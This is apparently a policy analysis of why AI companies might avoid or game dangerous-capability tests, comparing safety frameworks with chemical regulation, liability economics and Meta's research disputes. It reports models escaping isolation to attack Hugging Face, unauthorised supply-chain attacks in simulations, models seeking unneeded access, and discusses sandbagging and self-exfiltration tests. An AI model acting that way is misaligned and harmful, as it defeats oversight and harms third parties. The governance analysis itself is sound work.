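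The pause lasted about two months and did not stop the institute from publishing unwelcome results. On September 28, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations had no real maintainer for the model to deceive. They may be less realistic, but they let evaluators study much the same behaviour that had caused the incident.

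AI companies kept releasing models while the institute's testing was paused. Kelly reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. When developers release models during an outside tester's pause, the public gets less independent evidence about each one. A company that pauses its own tests can avoid this problem by delaying any release that depends on them.

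### How to refuse a reckless test without avoiding an unwelcome one

OpenAI and AISI both described the tests that went wrong as "routine". This may partly explain why they went wrong, because people rarely ask whether a routine activity is still safe. An approval should therefore apply to a particular model and expire when a more capable one arrives. AISI's decision about internet access might have been reasonable for the models it first considered, but nobody had to reconsider it for Mythos 5.

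Evaluators should also have to justify each safeguard they want to remove. They may need to switch off refusals, but would rarely have a good reason to switch off monitoring. They might need internet access to download tools, but could often use a fixed set of approved downloads. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026 as guidance for leaders who authorise such tests, makes a similar distinction. It does not ask organisations to stop running tests with reduced safeguards, but advises them to limit the model's permissions, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely on the model's instructions or built-in safeguards alone.

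Stopping a test should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on call should be able to pause a run without first proving that it is dangerous. Restarting it should require approval from a senior person who does not depend on the result and has a written explanation of what the model did and why. At OpenAI, that person would have had to ask on July 7 whether engineers had fixed the service and why models were seeking access they did not need.

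These rules would make reckless tests less likely, but they would also give a reluctant company more opportunities to refuse. Anyone who refuses a test should therefore have to state what would change the decision and by when the company will try again. Suppose a security team objects to a test in which a model tries to copy its own weights out of a replica of the company's servers. The team could ask the evaluators to disconnect the replica from every other network and replace the weights with a worthless file. If the model copied that file out of the replica, it would demonstrate most of the skill without releasing anything valuable. A flat refusal on safety grounds would be hard to justify if the test could be run this way.

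Sometimes no safe version of a test exists. The company should then assume that the model has the ability, at least if the danger is on the company's own list and simpler tests cannot rule out the ability. OpenAI's framework already lists a similar assumption as a possible response to sandbagging. With such a rule, a company would gain little by calling a test too dangerous, because it would need the same safeguards as for a model that had passed the threshold.

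The rule risks pushing companies towards reckless tests, since only a test could prove the model harmless, so the person who approves the test should not be responsible for the launch. Companies would also have to protect against abilities that their models do not have until someone found a safer way to test. That burden would give them a reason to pay for one.

The board can also compare how a company treats its tests with how it treats its other work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused a wide range of research on its most capable models and moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first. Less than three weeks after it blocked the test behind the incident, it had enough evidence from other evaluations to warn that Astra might be critically dangerous. This suggests that OpenAI still wanted to find out what its models could do. If a company instead said a model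 was too dangerous to test in an isolated environment, while its own engineers used it every day with internet access, directors would have good reason to doubt that safety was the real objection.

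## Whether costly commitments discourage companies from looking

A company may also avoid a test because it expects that acting on the result would be expensive. This is strategic ignorance: choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring costs or duties. It differs from ordinary ignorance, where the company didn't think of the test or couldn't afford it, and from concealment, where the company runs the test and hides the result.

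Safety frameworks could encourage strategic ignorance because many of their duties begin when a company finds that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic has made a version of this argument about itself. According to GovAI, one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A company in that position also has some incentive not to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

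### A model of the decision to test

Suppose a company is deciding whether to test a new model for a dangerous capability. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the model has the capability.
- S is the cost of the safeguards that a finding triggers, including any delay to the launch.
- H is the harm that the company itself would bear if the model had the capability and the company released it unguarded.
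- k is the cost of the test.

For now, we assume that the test is always right and that the safeguards remove the harm. If safeguards are required only when a test finds a dangerous capability, a company that tests pays k for the test and, with probability p, S for safeguards, so its expected cost is k + pS. A company that doesn't test pays for neither but risks the harm, at an expected cost of pH.

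If p = 0.3 and, in millions of dollars, S = 100, H = 40 and k = 5, then testing costs 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35, while not testing costs 0.3 × 40 = 12. A company that cares only about these costs will not test.

H can be lower than S because most of the harm from something like an engineered virus would fall on other people. If the total harm to everyone were 1,000, the expected harm from skipping the test would be 300, and the company would skip it to save 23.

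Cheaper tests would not solve this problem. The company tests only if k is less than p(H − S). When the safeguards cost the company more than the harm would, p(H − S) is negative, so the company would turn down even a free test. With k still at 5, it would test only if the safeguards cost less than about 23 or its own share of the harm exceeded about 117.

The company is also more reluctant to test when it thinks it is more likely to find the capability. If p is the chance of finding it, testing costs 5 + 60p more than not testing, which is 8 when p is 5% but 59 when p is 90%. Such a company would be least reluctant to run tests that it expected to find nothing. Directors who see a long list of negative results could therefore ask how likely the evaluators had thought a positive result was before they ran the tests.

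If the company had promised nothing, it could run the test and then decide whether to pay for safeguards. It would decline, because the safeguards cost 100 and the harm costs it only 40. Testing would then cost 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17. So the commitment accounts for 18 of the 23 units that separate testing from not testing, and the price of the test accounts for the other 5.

If the harm would cost the company more than the safeguards, the company would adopt them even without a commitment, so the commitment would give it no added reason to avoid testing. A commitment therefore discourages testing in the same cases where it would change what the company does.

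Dropping the commitment would not help much either. The company in the example would still prefer not to test, and if it tested and found the capability, it would go ahead without safeguards. Anthropic's rewritten policy is meant to get some benefit from honest assessments anyway, by letting the company report that a risk is high and explain why it is continuing. This gives outsiders information they can act on, but it weakens the promise. GovAI concluded that being honest about the constraints was better than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice.

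### Reversing the burden of proof

A rule could instead require safeguards unless the company rules the capability out. Not testing would then cost the full 100, while testing accurately would still cost 35 on average. The company would want to test, and would pay up to 70 for the chance to avoid unnecessary safeguards. If it thought the capability was almost certainly present, it might skip the test and install the safeguards, which would also protect the public.

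But this rule gives the company no reason to test well. Suppose another test costs the same but detects the capability only 20% of the time when it is present. Ten attempts would have roughly that chance of revealing the capability in a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts. The company pays 5 for the test, an expected 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 for safeguards, and an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 40 = 9.6 for harm that the test failed to predict. The total is 20.6, so the company saves 14.4 by choosing the worse test.

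| Rule | Company's choice | Expected cost to the company | Chance that it releases a dangerous model unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only after a finding | No test | 12 | 30% |
| Safeguards only after a finding | Accurate test | 35 | 0% |
| Safeguards unless ruled out | No test | 100 | 0% |
| Safeguards unless ruled out | Accurate test | 35 | 0% |
| Safeguards unless ruled out | Test that detects 20% | 20.6 | 24% |

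A negative result from the weak test barely lowers the chance that a model is dangerous. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the capability. The test would catch 6 of them and pass the other 24, along with the 70 harmless ones. About 26% of the models that passed would be dangerous, compared with 30% before testing.

The rule therefore has to set a standard for elicitation as well as require testing. It could, for example, limit the chance that a model has the capability despite a negative result. Lowering that chance from 26% to 5% would require a test that detects the capability at least 88% of the time. The company would also have to justify its starting estimate, because if it could declare a 5% chance from the start, it would not need to test.

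A rule can also specify the effort that goes into a test, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the time skilled engineers spend on it. Such requirements can be too narrow. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of US bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule requiring 200 attempts at self-exfiltration could similarly leave out the tool that would have let one succeed.

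A regulator could also inspect tests afterward and punish companies for poor ones. If an inspector had a 10% chance of exposing the weak test, the penalty would have to be more than 144 to outweigh the company's saving of 14.4.

Reversing the burden of proof means a company must adopt safeguards unless it can rule out a danger. When no good test exists, this makes companies pay for safeguards they may not need. It also makes it more important who writes the list of dangers, because a company doesn't have to rule out a danger that isn't listed. Someone who wanted to avoid the cost of a self-exfiltration test would then have a reason to argue against listing self-exfiltration.

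### What economists have found about liability and information

Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines how liability rules affect a party's decision to find out how much harm it might cause. Shavell showed that a company has the right incentive to investigate under strict liability, because it must pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. In the example, H would rise from 40 to 1,000, and the company would pay an expected 35 to avoid an expected 300.

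Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Whether the rule encourages the company to investigate its risks properly depends on how the law defines that care. If courts require adequate investigation, the company has good reason to do it. If they judge only its precautions, it may gather too much information or too little. Many duties in safety frameworks have this weakness because they concern what a company does after it finds a dangerous capability.

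*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reviews this work and notes that Louis Kaplow and Shavell reached a more optimistic conclusion about negligence in another 1992 paper. They argued that a negligence rule gives companies more than enough incentive to learn about risk, because a company that meets the standard avoids all liability.

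Strict liability works less well when the harm is very large. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a pandemic could cost more than any AI company is worth. Suppose the company in the example would go bankrupt after paying 100. Not testing would then cost it at most 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it would again prefer not to test, however many people its model might harm. Victims would also have to show that the company's model contributed to the harm, which could be hard if the attacker had used several models and left no record.

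Insurance can further weaken a company's incentive to look for dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a cautious company that doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous. Without investigating, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it can choose better precautions, but it may also learn that its activity is dangerous and have to pay much more for insurance. They show that the company may prefer not to know even when the information is free. Their analysis covers only penalties that insurance can pay for, so it applies better to lawsuits than to a pause in development.

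A duty to publish results can also discourage testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies can pay to learn how harmful their products are, and customers buy less when they expect more harm. If disclosure is voluntary, a company will announce good news and keep quiet about bad news. Silence makes customers only somewhat suspicious, because a silent company may not have tested. If the law requires disclosure, the company can no longer hide bad news, so a test is worth less to it.

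In a simple example, testing is worth more than twice as much to a company that may hide its results as to one that must publish them. Suppose a product is equally likely to cause harm of 0 or 8 and costs nothing to make. Its sales equal 10 minus its price minus the harm customers expect. At the best price, the company earns 25 if customers know the harm is 0, and 1 if they know it is 8. If nobody has tested, customers expect harm of 4 and the company earns 9. A company that must publish its results earns 13 on average if it tests, so the test is worth 4 to it. If companies may hide their results and half of them have tested, a company that publishes nothing earns about 5.4, while one that tests earns about 15.2 on average, so the test is worth almost 10.

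In this example, the duty to publish more than halves the value of testing but does not eliminate it, because the company can still use what it learns to set a better price. A safety framework can reduce that value more, since a finding may require a large fixed expense. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, depending on the circumstances, and that if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also require disclosure.

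Society does not always lose when companies investigate less. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are allowed to withhold information have too strong an incentive to gather it, and that requiring disclosure is better for society. The paper distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can make something more valuable. A dangerous-capability test produces the second kind if the company can still add safeguards, so discouraging such tests would probably do harm.

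The risk of leaks can also discourage testing. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* examines sellers who are strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about before some customers suffered it. Such a seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or try to fix a harmful product and make the public less likely to detect the harm. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore make a company less willing to test, unless something else requires it to.

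### Reasons a company would still want to know

So far, the company in the example gains nothing from a test except information that may oblige it to pay for safeguards. Real companies have other reasons to test. If those reasons were worth more than 23 to the company in the example, it would test even if its duties applied only after a finding.

For some dangers, the answer could easily be worth that much commercially. A test of how well a model finds software flaws also shows how useful it would be to a company that wants to fix them. A test of automated AI research shows how much of its own work a developer could hand over to the model. But few customers would pay extra for a model that can copy its own weights out of a secure server. Commercial interest should therefore make companies more willing to test for cyber and research skills than for self-exfiltration.

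OpenAI's list of Tracked Categories partly fits this pattern because it leaves out replication. But this is weak evidence of strategic ignorance. Replication is also harder to measure, and the list includes biological weapons, even though safeguards against them can annoy paying customers such as biologists.

Customers and staff can also push a company to look for dangers it would rather ignore. A bank that lets a model move money will want evidence that the model does not deceive its supervisors. Some researchers join a company to reduce catastrophic risks, and may leave or complain publicly if managers refuse to let them look. Replacing them is expensive, so the company has a reason to approve some tests it would not otherwise choose.

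Reputation matters most when somebody else is likely to find the danger, and not testing is then much less attractive. Suppose an outside tester has a 70% chance of finding the capability soon after release, before it does any harm. If the tester finds it, the company would pay 100 for the safeguards and lose another 50 to disruption and embarrassment. The expected cost of not testing would be 0.3 × (0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 40) = 35.1, slightly more than the cost of testing.

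A public commitment can add to this pressure. GovAI argued that Anthropic's earlier promise to pause had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. In the example, such a promise would increase H as well as the cost of a finding. The promise would encourage testing if people punished the company for missing a danger, but not if they punished it only for ignoring one it had found.

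A finding also costs a company less once it has built the safeguards. A company that already filters dangerous biology requests for one model may be able to extend the filters to the next one cheaply. Strategic ignorance is therefore most tempting just before a company first crosses a threshold. Governments or research funders could reduce the temptation by paying for safeguards that any developer could use, and companies could reduce it by building safeguards before they need them.

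These incentives may lead a company to test but not to report the result honestly. Suppose the test has a commercial value of 10 to the company. Testing and obeying the commitment costs 35 − 10 = 25, and not testing costs 12. Testing in secret and ignoring a bad result costs only 17 − 10 = 7, so an unscrupulous company would do that. If a regulator then raised the expected penalty for hiding results above 5, not testing would become the cheapest option, and the company would stop testing. To get both tests and honest reports, the regulator would also have to raise the cost of not testing.

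### The studies that US chemical companies had not reported

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 provides a large test of these predictions. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces this rule to vinyl chloride, a plastics ingredient that causes cancer, and counts more than 20,000 reports since 1977. The section does not require companies to look for such information, so the model predicts that it will discourage testing.

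Chemical companies made much the same argument. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) records their complaint that very high penalties discouraged them from auditing and reporting past studies. The law then allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a single study left unreported for a year could in theory have cost a company more than $9 million. The companies had an obvious interest in lower penalties, but their reasoning was sound, because searching old files could only increase the number of violations a company knew about.

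The EPA responded with a one-time offer. Companies that signed up would search their files and pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. A company with only animal studies would reach the limit at its 167th study and could submit the rest without paying more. The EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that didn't sign up.

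By 1996, the EPA had settled with 123 companies, which had handed over more than 10,000 studies. This suggests that the cost of a finding strongly affects whether companies report it. But because the EPA introduced the lower penalties and the threat to companies that refused at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The case is better evidence of concealment than of strategic ignorance. The companies ran or obtained the studies even though the reporting duty gave them a reason not to. They had reasons to want the information, such as protecting workers, preparing for lawsuits and satisfying regulators in other countries. This fits the prediction that a company with enough to gain from a test may run it and keep quiet about the result.

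Some companies may not have thought they were hiding anything. The EPA found that they were wrongly dismissing worrying results after weighing them against the other evidence about a chemical. The agency thought that certain serious effects, such as a significant increase in tumours in an animal study, should be considered for immediate reporting without such an assessment. AI companies give themselves similar discretion when they weigh a high test score against other evidence. Requiring them to report the score before interpreting it would make a bad result harder to explain away, but would also produce more false alarms.

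The comparison with AI fails in an important respect, because section 8(e) requires a company to send a report, not to install safeguards or stop selling the chemical. For much of the law's history, the EPA rarely imposed safeguards or sales bans. In 1994, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the EPA had used its power over unreasonable risks to regulate only four new and five existing chemicals. The EPA had to present substantial evidence that a regulation's benefits outweighed its costs, and in 1991 a court rejected an asbestos rule that the agency had spent years developing.

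The expected cost of a report therefore came largely from lawsuits and lost customers. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, said that it is hard to keep selling chemicals "when people know they likely cause cancer" (The Intercept, 2021). The EPA had stopped posting the reports publicly during the first Trump administration, and close observers of the industry suspected that companies had pressured it to do so. Keeping reports private may make companies more willing to submit them, but then the public has to rely on the agency to read them. In October 2025, the agency announced that it had cleared a review backlog of more than 3,000 notifications (EPA, 2025).

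Unreported studies are also easier to find than studies that were never done. The chemical companies' files contained thousands of reports that an auditor could read. If an AI company decides not to run a self-exfiltration test, its files may contain only a rejected proposal, or nothing at all. An amnesty like the EPA's could bring out results that AI companies have kept to themselves, but it could not provide results for tests they never ran.

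### Europe's "no data, no market" rule

The European Union instead requires chemical companies to provide hazard data before they sell. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it first and include data about its hazards. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The regulation's phrase for this rule is "no data, no market". A company that refuses to look for hazards can't sell the substance, so it no longer saves money by staying ignorant.

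Until 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually had to show that an existing chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that people had substantial exposure to it, before it could require tests. The less a company knew about its chemical, the harder it could be for the agency to justify ordering a test. Congress changed the law that year so that the EPA can order tests when it needs the information for a risk evaluation.

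By its last main registration deadline, in 2018, the EU had data on more than 20,000 substances. But when the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 registrations that year, it found important safety information missing in about three-quarters of them. The agency chose many of these because it already had concerns, so the share for all registrations was probably lower. The result still fits the prediction that companies will supply cheap or incomplete evidence if it gets them the same access to the market as better evidence.

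From the start, REACH set out approved test methods and required laboratories to follow recognised standards of good practice. Companies can sometimes avoid a new test by arguing that a similar substance has already passed it, which saves animals and money but leaves room for weak arguments. The law initially required the agency to check only 5% of the registrations in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this to 20% after the poor results. A standard for elicitation would need similar checks, because a company could meet it on paper with a half-hearted attempt.

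The comparison with AI is useful mainly for what it shows about incentives. REACH usually requires a company to provide data on a substance, not proof that the substance is safe, so it does not reverse the burden of proof as fully as the model does. Chemical tests are also more settled. A chemical stays the same, and a good study can remain useful for decades. Results for AI models go out of date much sooner, so a "no data, no market" rule for AI would need to require repeated tests, and regulators would have to update the methods much faster than they do for chemicals.

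A rule about market access would also come too late for some AI dangers. A model can copy itself out of its developer's servers (self-exfiltration) before the company sells it to anyone. To address this, the rule would have to apply before the company gave a model broad access to internal systems.

### Meta's research on children

The chemical cases mostly concern results that companies already had or tests that the law required. In September 2025, four current and former employees of Meta, which makes virtual-reality headsets, gave the US Congress documents and statements alleging that the company had restricted what its researchers could find out about the safety of young people in virtual reality. They claimed that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked the research.

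According to the employees, Meta tightened its rules after Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. Researchers working on sensitive subjects could involve lawyers early, so that legal privilege might protect their communications, or describe their findings in vaguer terms. If this is true, it closely matches Lee's prediction that the fear of leaks can lead a company to investigate less. The public learned a good deal about Meta's products from Haugen's disclosures, but they may also have made it harder for her former colleagues to do such research.

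The clearest allegation of strategic ignorance concerned children under 13. US privacy law places special duties on a general-purpose online service when it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that the company deliberately ignored the many young children using its headsets, because acknowledging them would have required it to remove them. In the terms of the model, Meta could easily have counted the children but would have lost users by acting on the count.

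Meta denied that it had suppressed research and said the employees had combined a few examples to support a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on social issues, including youth safety and well-being. In reply to a claim that a manager had ordered evidence about a child to be deleted, the company said that privacy laws require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

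That number of studies makes it unlikely that Meta had a general policy of not looking, but it doesn't settle the narrower allegations. A company could approve 180 studies and still block the few that would have triggered expensive duties. It would help to know how many proposals Meta rejected, who rejected them and what lawyers changed in the ones that went ahead.

A related dispute concerns a study Meta began in 2020. In court filings made public in November 2025, lawyers for US school districts alleged that Meta stopped the research after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers. This was a real weakness, but a company that wanted to know the answer could have designed a better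 study. Whether Meta tried to do that would be better evidence of its motives than its decision to stop.

The comparison between Meta and AI labs has limits here too. Meta's researchers were studying people, including children, whose privacy can be a good reason not to collect or keep data. An AI company rarely has that reason when it tests whether its own model can escape from an isolated server. Meta also faced legal duties and lawsuits over harm that people said was already happening, whereas AI companies wrote many of their own commitments about harm that may never happen. An AI company that finds a commitment too burdensome can try to avoid findings that would trigger it, but it can also rewrite the commitment, whereas Meta could not rewrite privacy law.

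## What companies did when results came near a threshold

When a test result comes close to a threshold, a company can add safeguards, argue that the model is still below the threshold, or change the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have between them done all three since 2025. They have seldom announced that a model had definitely crossed a threshold. Usually they could no longer rule out a crossing and had to decide whether to treat the model as if it had crossed.

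### Anthropic's biology safeguards in May 2025

Since October 2024, Anthropic's own rules had required it to show that each model was "sufficiently far" from its thresholds. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed. The threshold at issue covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. A model that reached it needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which included tighter security for the model's weights and filters to block dangerous requests.

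Claude Opus 4 came close to the threshold. In Anthropic's written trial of weapons planning, people who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. This did not prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, since a good plan on paper can fail in a laboratory. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, explaining that it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

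Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 was dangerous, so if Anthropic had waited for proof, it might still be waiting. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from about the same period, found no significant benefit for novices but was too small to rule one out.

Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a capable government, from the threats it covered. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It called the revision minor, and there is a case for the change, because few companies could stop a skilled engineer with legitimate access from stealing files. But the timing suggests Anthropic may not have been confident of meeting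 the earlier wording by the launch. The change also matters for self-exfiltration, since a model that works inside a company may have much of the access and skill of a sophisticated insider.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

By February 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with automated AI research. A model would cross the lower of its two thresholds for this if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

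On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

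This was a sensible response to a doubtful result. Anthropic had already promised to do much of the work that would have been required if the model had reached the threshold, so it had less to gain by concluding that the model was below it. Other companies could also prepare for the next threshold as soon as the evidence becomes unclear.

Anthropic's 2026 ruling on automated research was weaker than its 2025 ruling on biology. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out the danger and treated a model as if it had crossed the threshold. In 2026, it relied on judgement to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, and outsiders could not repeat that judgement as they could repeat a test. METR later found problems with the survey that Anthropic used as evidence about automated research in its February Risk Report.

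### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Two weeks after the ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the threshold with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24. The table compares what a finding required before and after the change, based on the policy and GovAI's comparison.

| What Anthropic finds | Before (version 2.2) | After (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
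| A model can greatly help more capable groups, such as expert teams or state programmes | Safeguards stronger than ASL-3 | ASL-3 safeguards for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the worst threats |
| A model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | An affirmative case about misalignment | No separate threshold |
| A model can dramatically speed up AI research | Security stronger than ASL-3 | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed Risk Reports |
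| The required safeguards are not ready | A pause, with an exception for competition | No general duty to pause |

Anthropic mainly gave up promises about more capable models, including protection against governments trying to steal its weights. It had never clearly defined those standards, and it did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Under the new policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry and publishes its own plans in a "roadmap" of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

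Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective-action problem. The total danger from AI depends on every developer, so one company cannot make the world safe by pausing. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A promise to pause regardless of what others did could therefore make the world less safe.

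Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but says it wants to prepare because the situation looks likely. If other companies would use a pause only to catch up, Anthropic is right that pausing alone would achieve little. But a pause could also persuade governments that the danger was real, or make it easier for a competitor's safety staff to ask for a pause there too. GovAI similarly wrote that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have helped solve the collective-action problem.

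The old promise also had an exception for competition, whose history GovAI traced in a footnote to its analysis. In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and it promised that it would then press the US government to act. Since the rewrite, Anthropic no longer starts from strong safeguards that it can lower if competitors don't match them. It starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

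Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must delay until its own protections are as good. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models and a single competitor without such an argument removes the duty in the second case. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this leaves the decision to the people the commitment was supposed to bind.

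Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. GovAI's reviewers at first reacted rather negatively, then became more positive about the new Risk Reports and roadmap. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they reported that some people had lost trust in the company because it had let them believe its promise to pause was binding. They argued that if only regulation could solve the collective-action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

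On November 18, before Anthropic's planned sale of shares, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

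The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done. In Anthropic's defense, it paused the general release of new advanced models that month, although no promise required it to. This is good evidence that a company can pause voluntarily, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if a pause threatened its survival, which is when a binding promise would matter most.

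### OpenAI's precautionary rating for biology

OpenAI faced much the same uncertainty about biology in 2025. It later recalled that its models were approaching the High threshold in June, when it described the protections it was preparing. Models that reach this threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, and treated it as having reached the threshold. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but had chosen to be cautious.

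More than a year later, the rating was still precautionary. OpenAI gave its Astra model four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set in advance the score on each that would suggest the model might qualify as High. Because the model refuses many dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Warning level |
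|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge usually learned only through practice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct answers, and on two if they do not. Counting them as correct exaggerates what the model knows, but it prevents the company from making a model look less capable by training it to refuse. OpenAI kept the High rating and noted that further laboratory studies might change it.

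OpenAI also concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a new threat. It used four tests, three of them new. Outside experts helped OpenAI set or adjust the warning levels for at least three tests, and OpenAI described the levels as preliminary. Astra scored well below the warning levels on several tests. For example, it scored 0.45 on predicting how well coronaviruses would enter cells, where the warning level was 0.75.

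A company could avoid an unwelcome result by replacing its tests as models approach a threshold. OpenAI made this easier to check by running the two tests it was retiring one last time. Astra scored 0% on one, where the warning level had been 30%, and 11% on the other, where it had been 90%. The old tests would not have changed the ruling, although a model that scores so low may have failed to understand the task.

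### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was less cautious about a danger for which it had no threshold. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI was therefore required to have safeguards against misalignment but did not. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said it had no evidence of this. The disagreement also had legal consequences because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

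Both sides could point to the same table in the framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment when it uses a High cyber model at large scale inside the company, and doesn't mention autonomy. In the column explaining the risk, OpenAI warns that models able to get past its monitoring or isolation could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, leave the company unable to track its other risks.

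The Midas Project's reading fits the text better than OpenAI's. A company that wanted to limit a requirement would normally write the limit into it. The framework also suggests elsewhere that any High model with long-range autonomy should have a report on misalignment safeguards, so the cyber rule would add much less if it applied only to models with that autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since the safeguards are meant to reduce the risk described beside them.

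OpenAI's reliance on missing evidence is a more serious problem than the ambiguous wording. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category, so OpenAI has no duty to measure it before each release and has set no threshold for it. On OpenAI's reading, the company could owe fewer safeguards because it had not developed a good test. It treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason why the safeguards did not apply, although it had treated uncertainty about biology as a reason for caution.

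OpenAI may have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex could not carry out a long attack by itself. But in July, later OpenAI models escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, which made the combination of hacking skill and autonomy look much less theoretical. A better rule would require the safeguards for every model rated High for cyber capability unless OpenAI could show that the model lacked the autonomy to misuse its skills.

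### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The Astra case is the clearest example of a company reporting a finding that could restrict its work under its own framework. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

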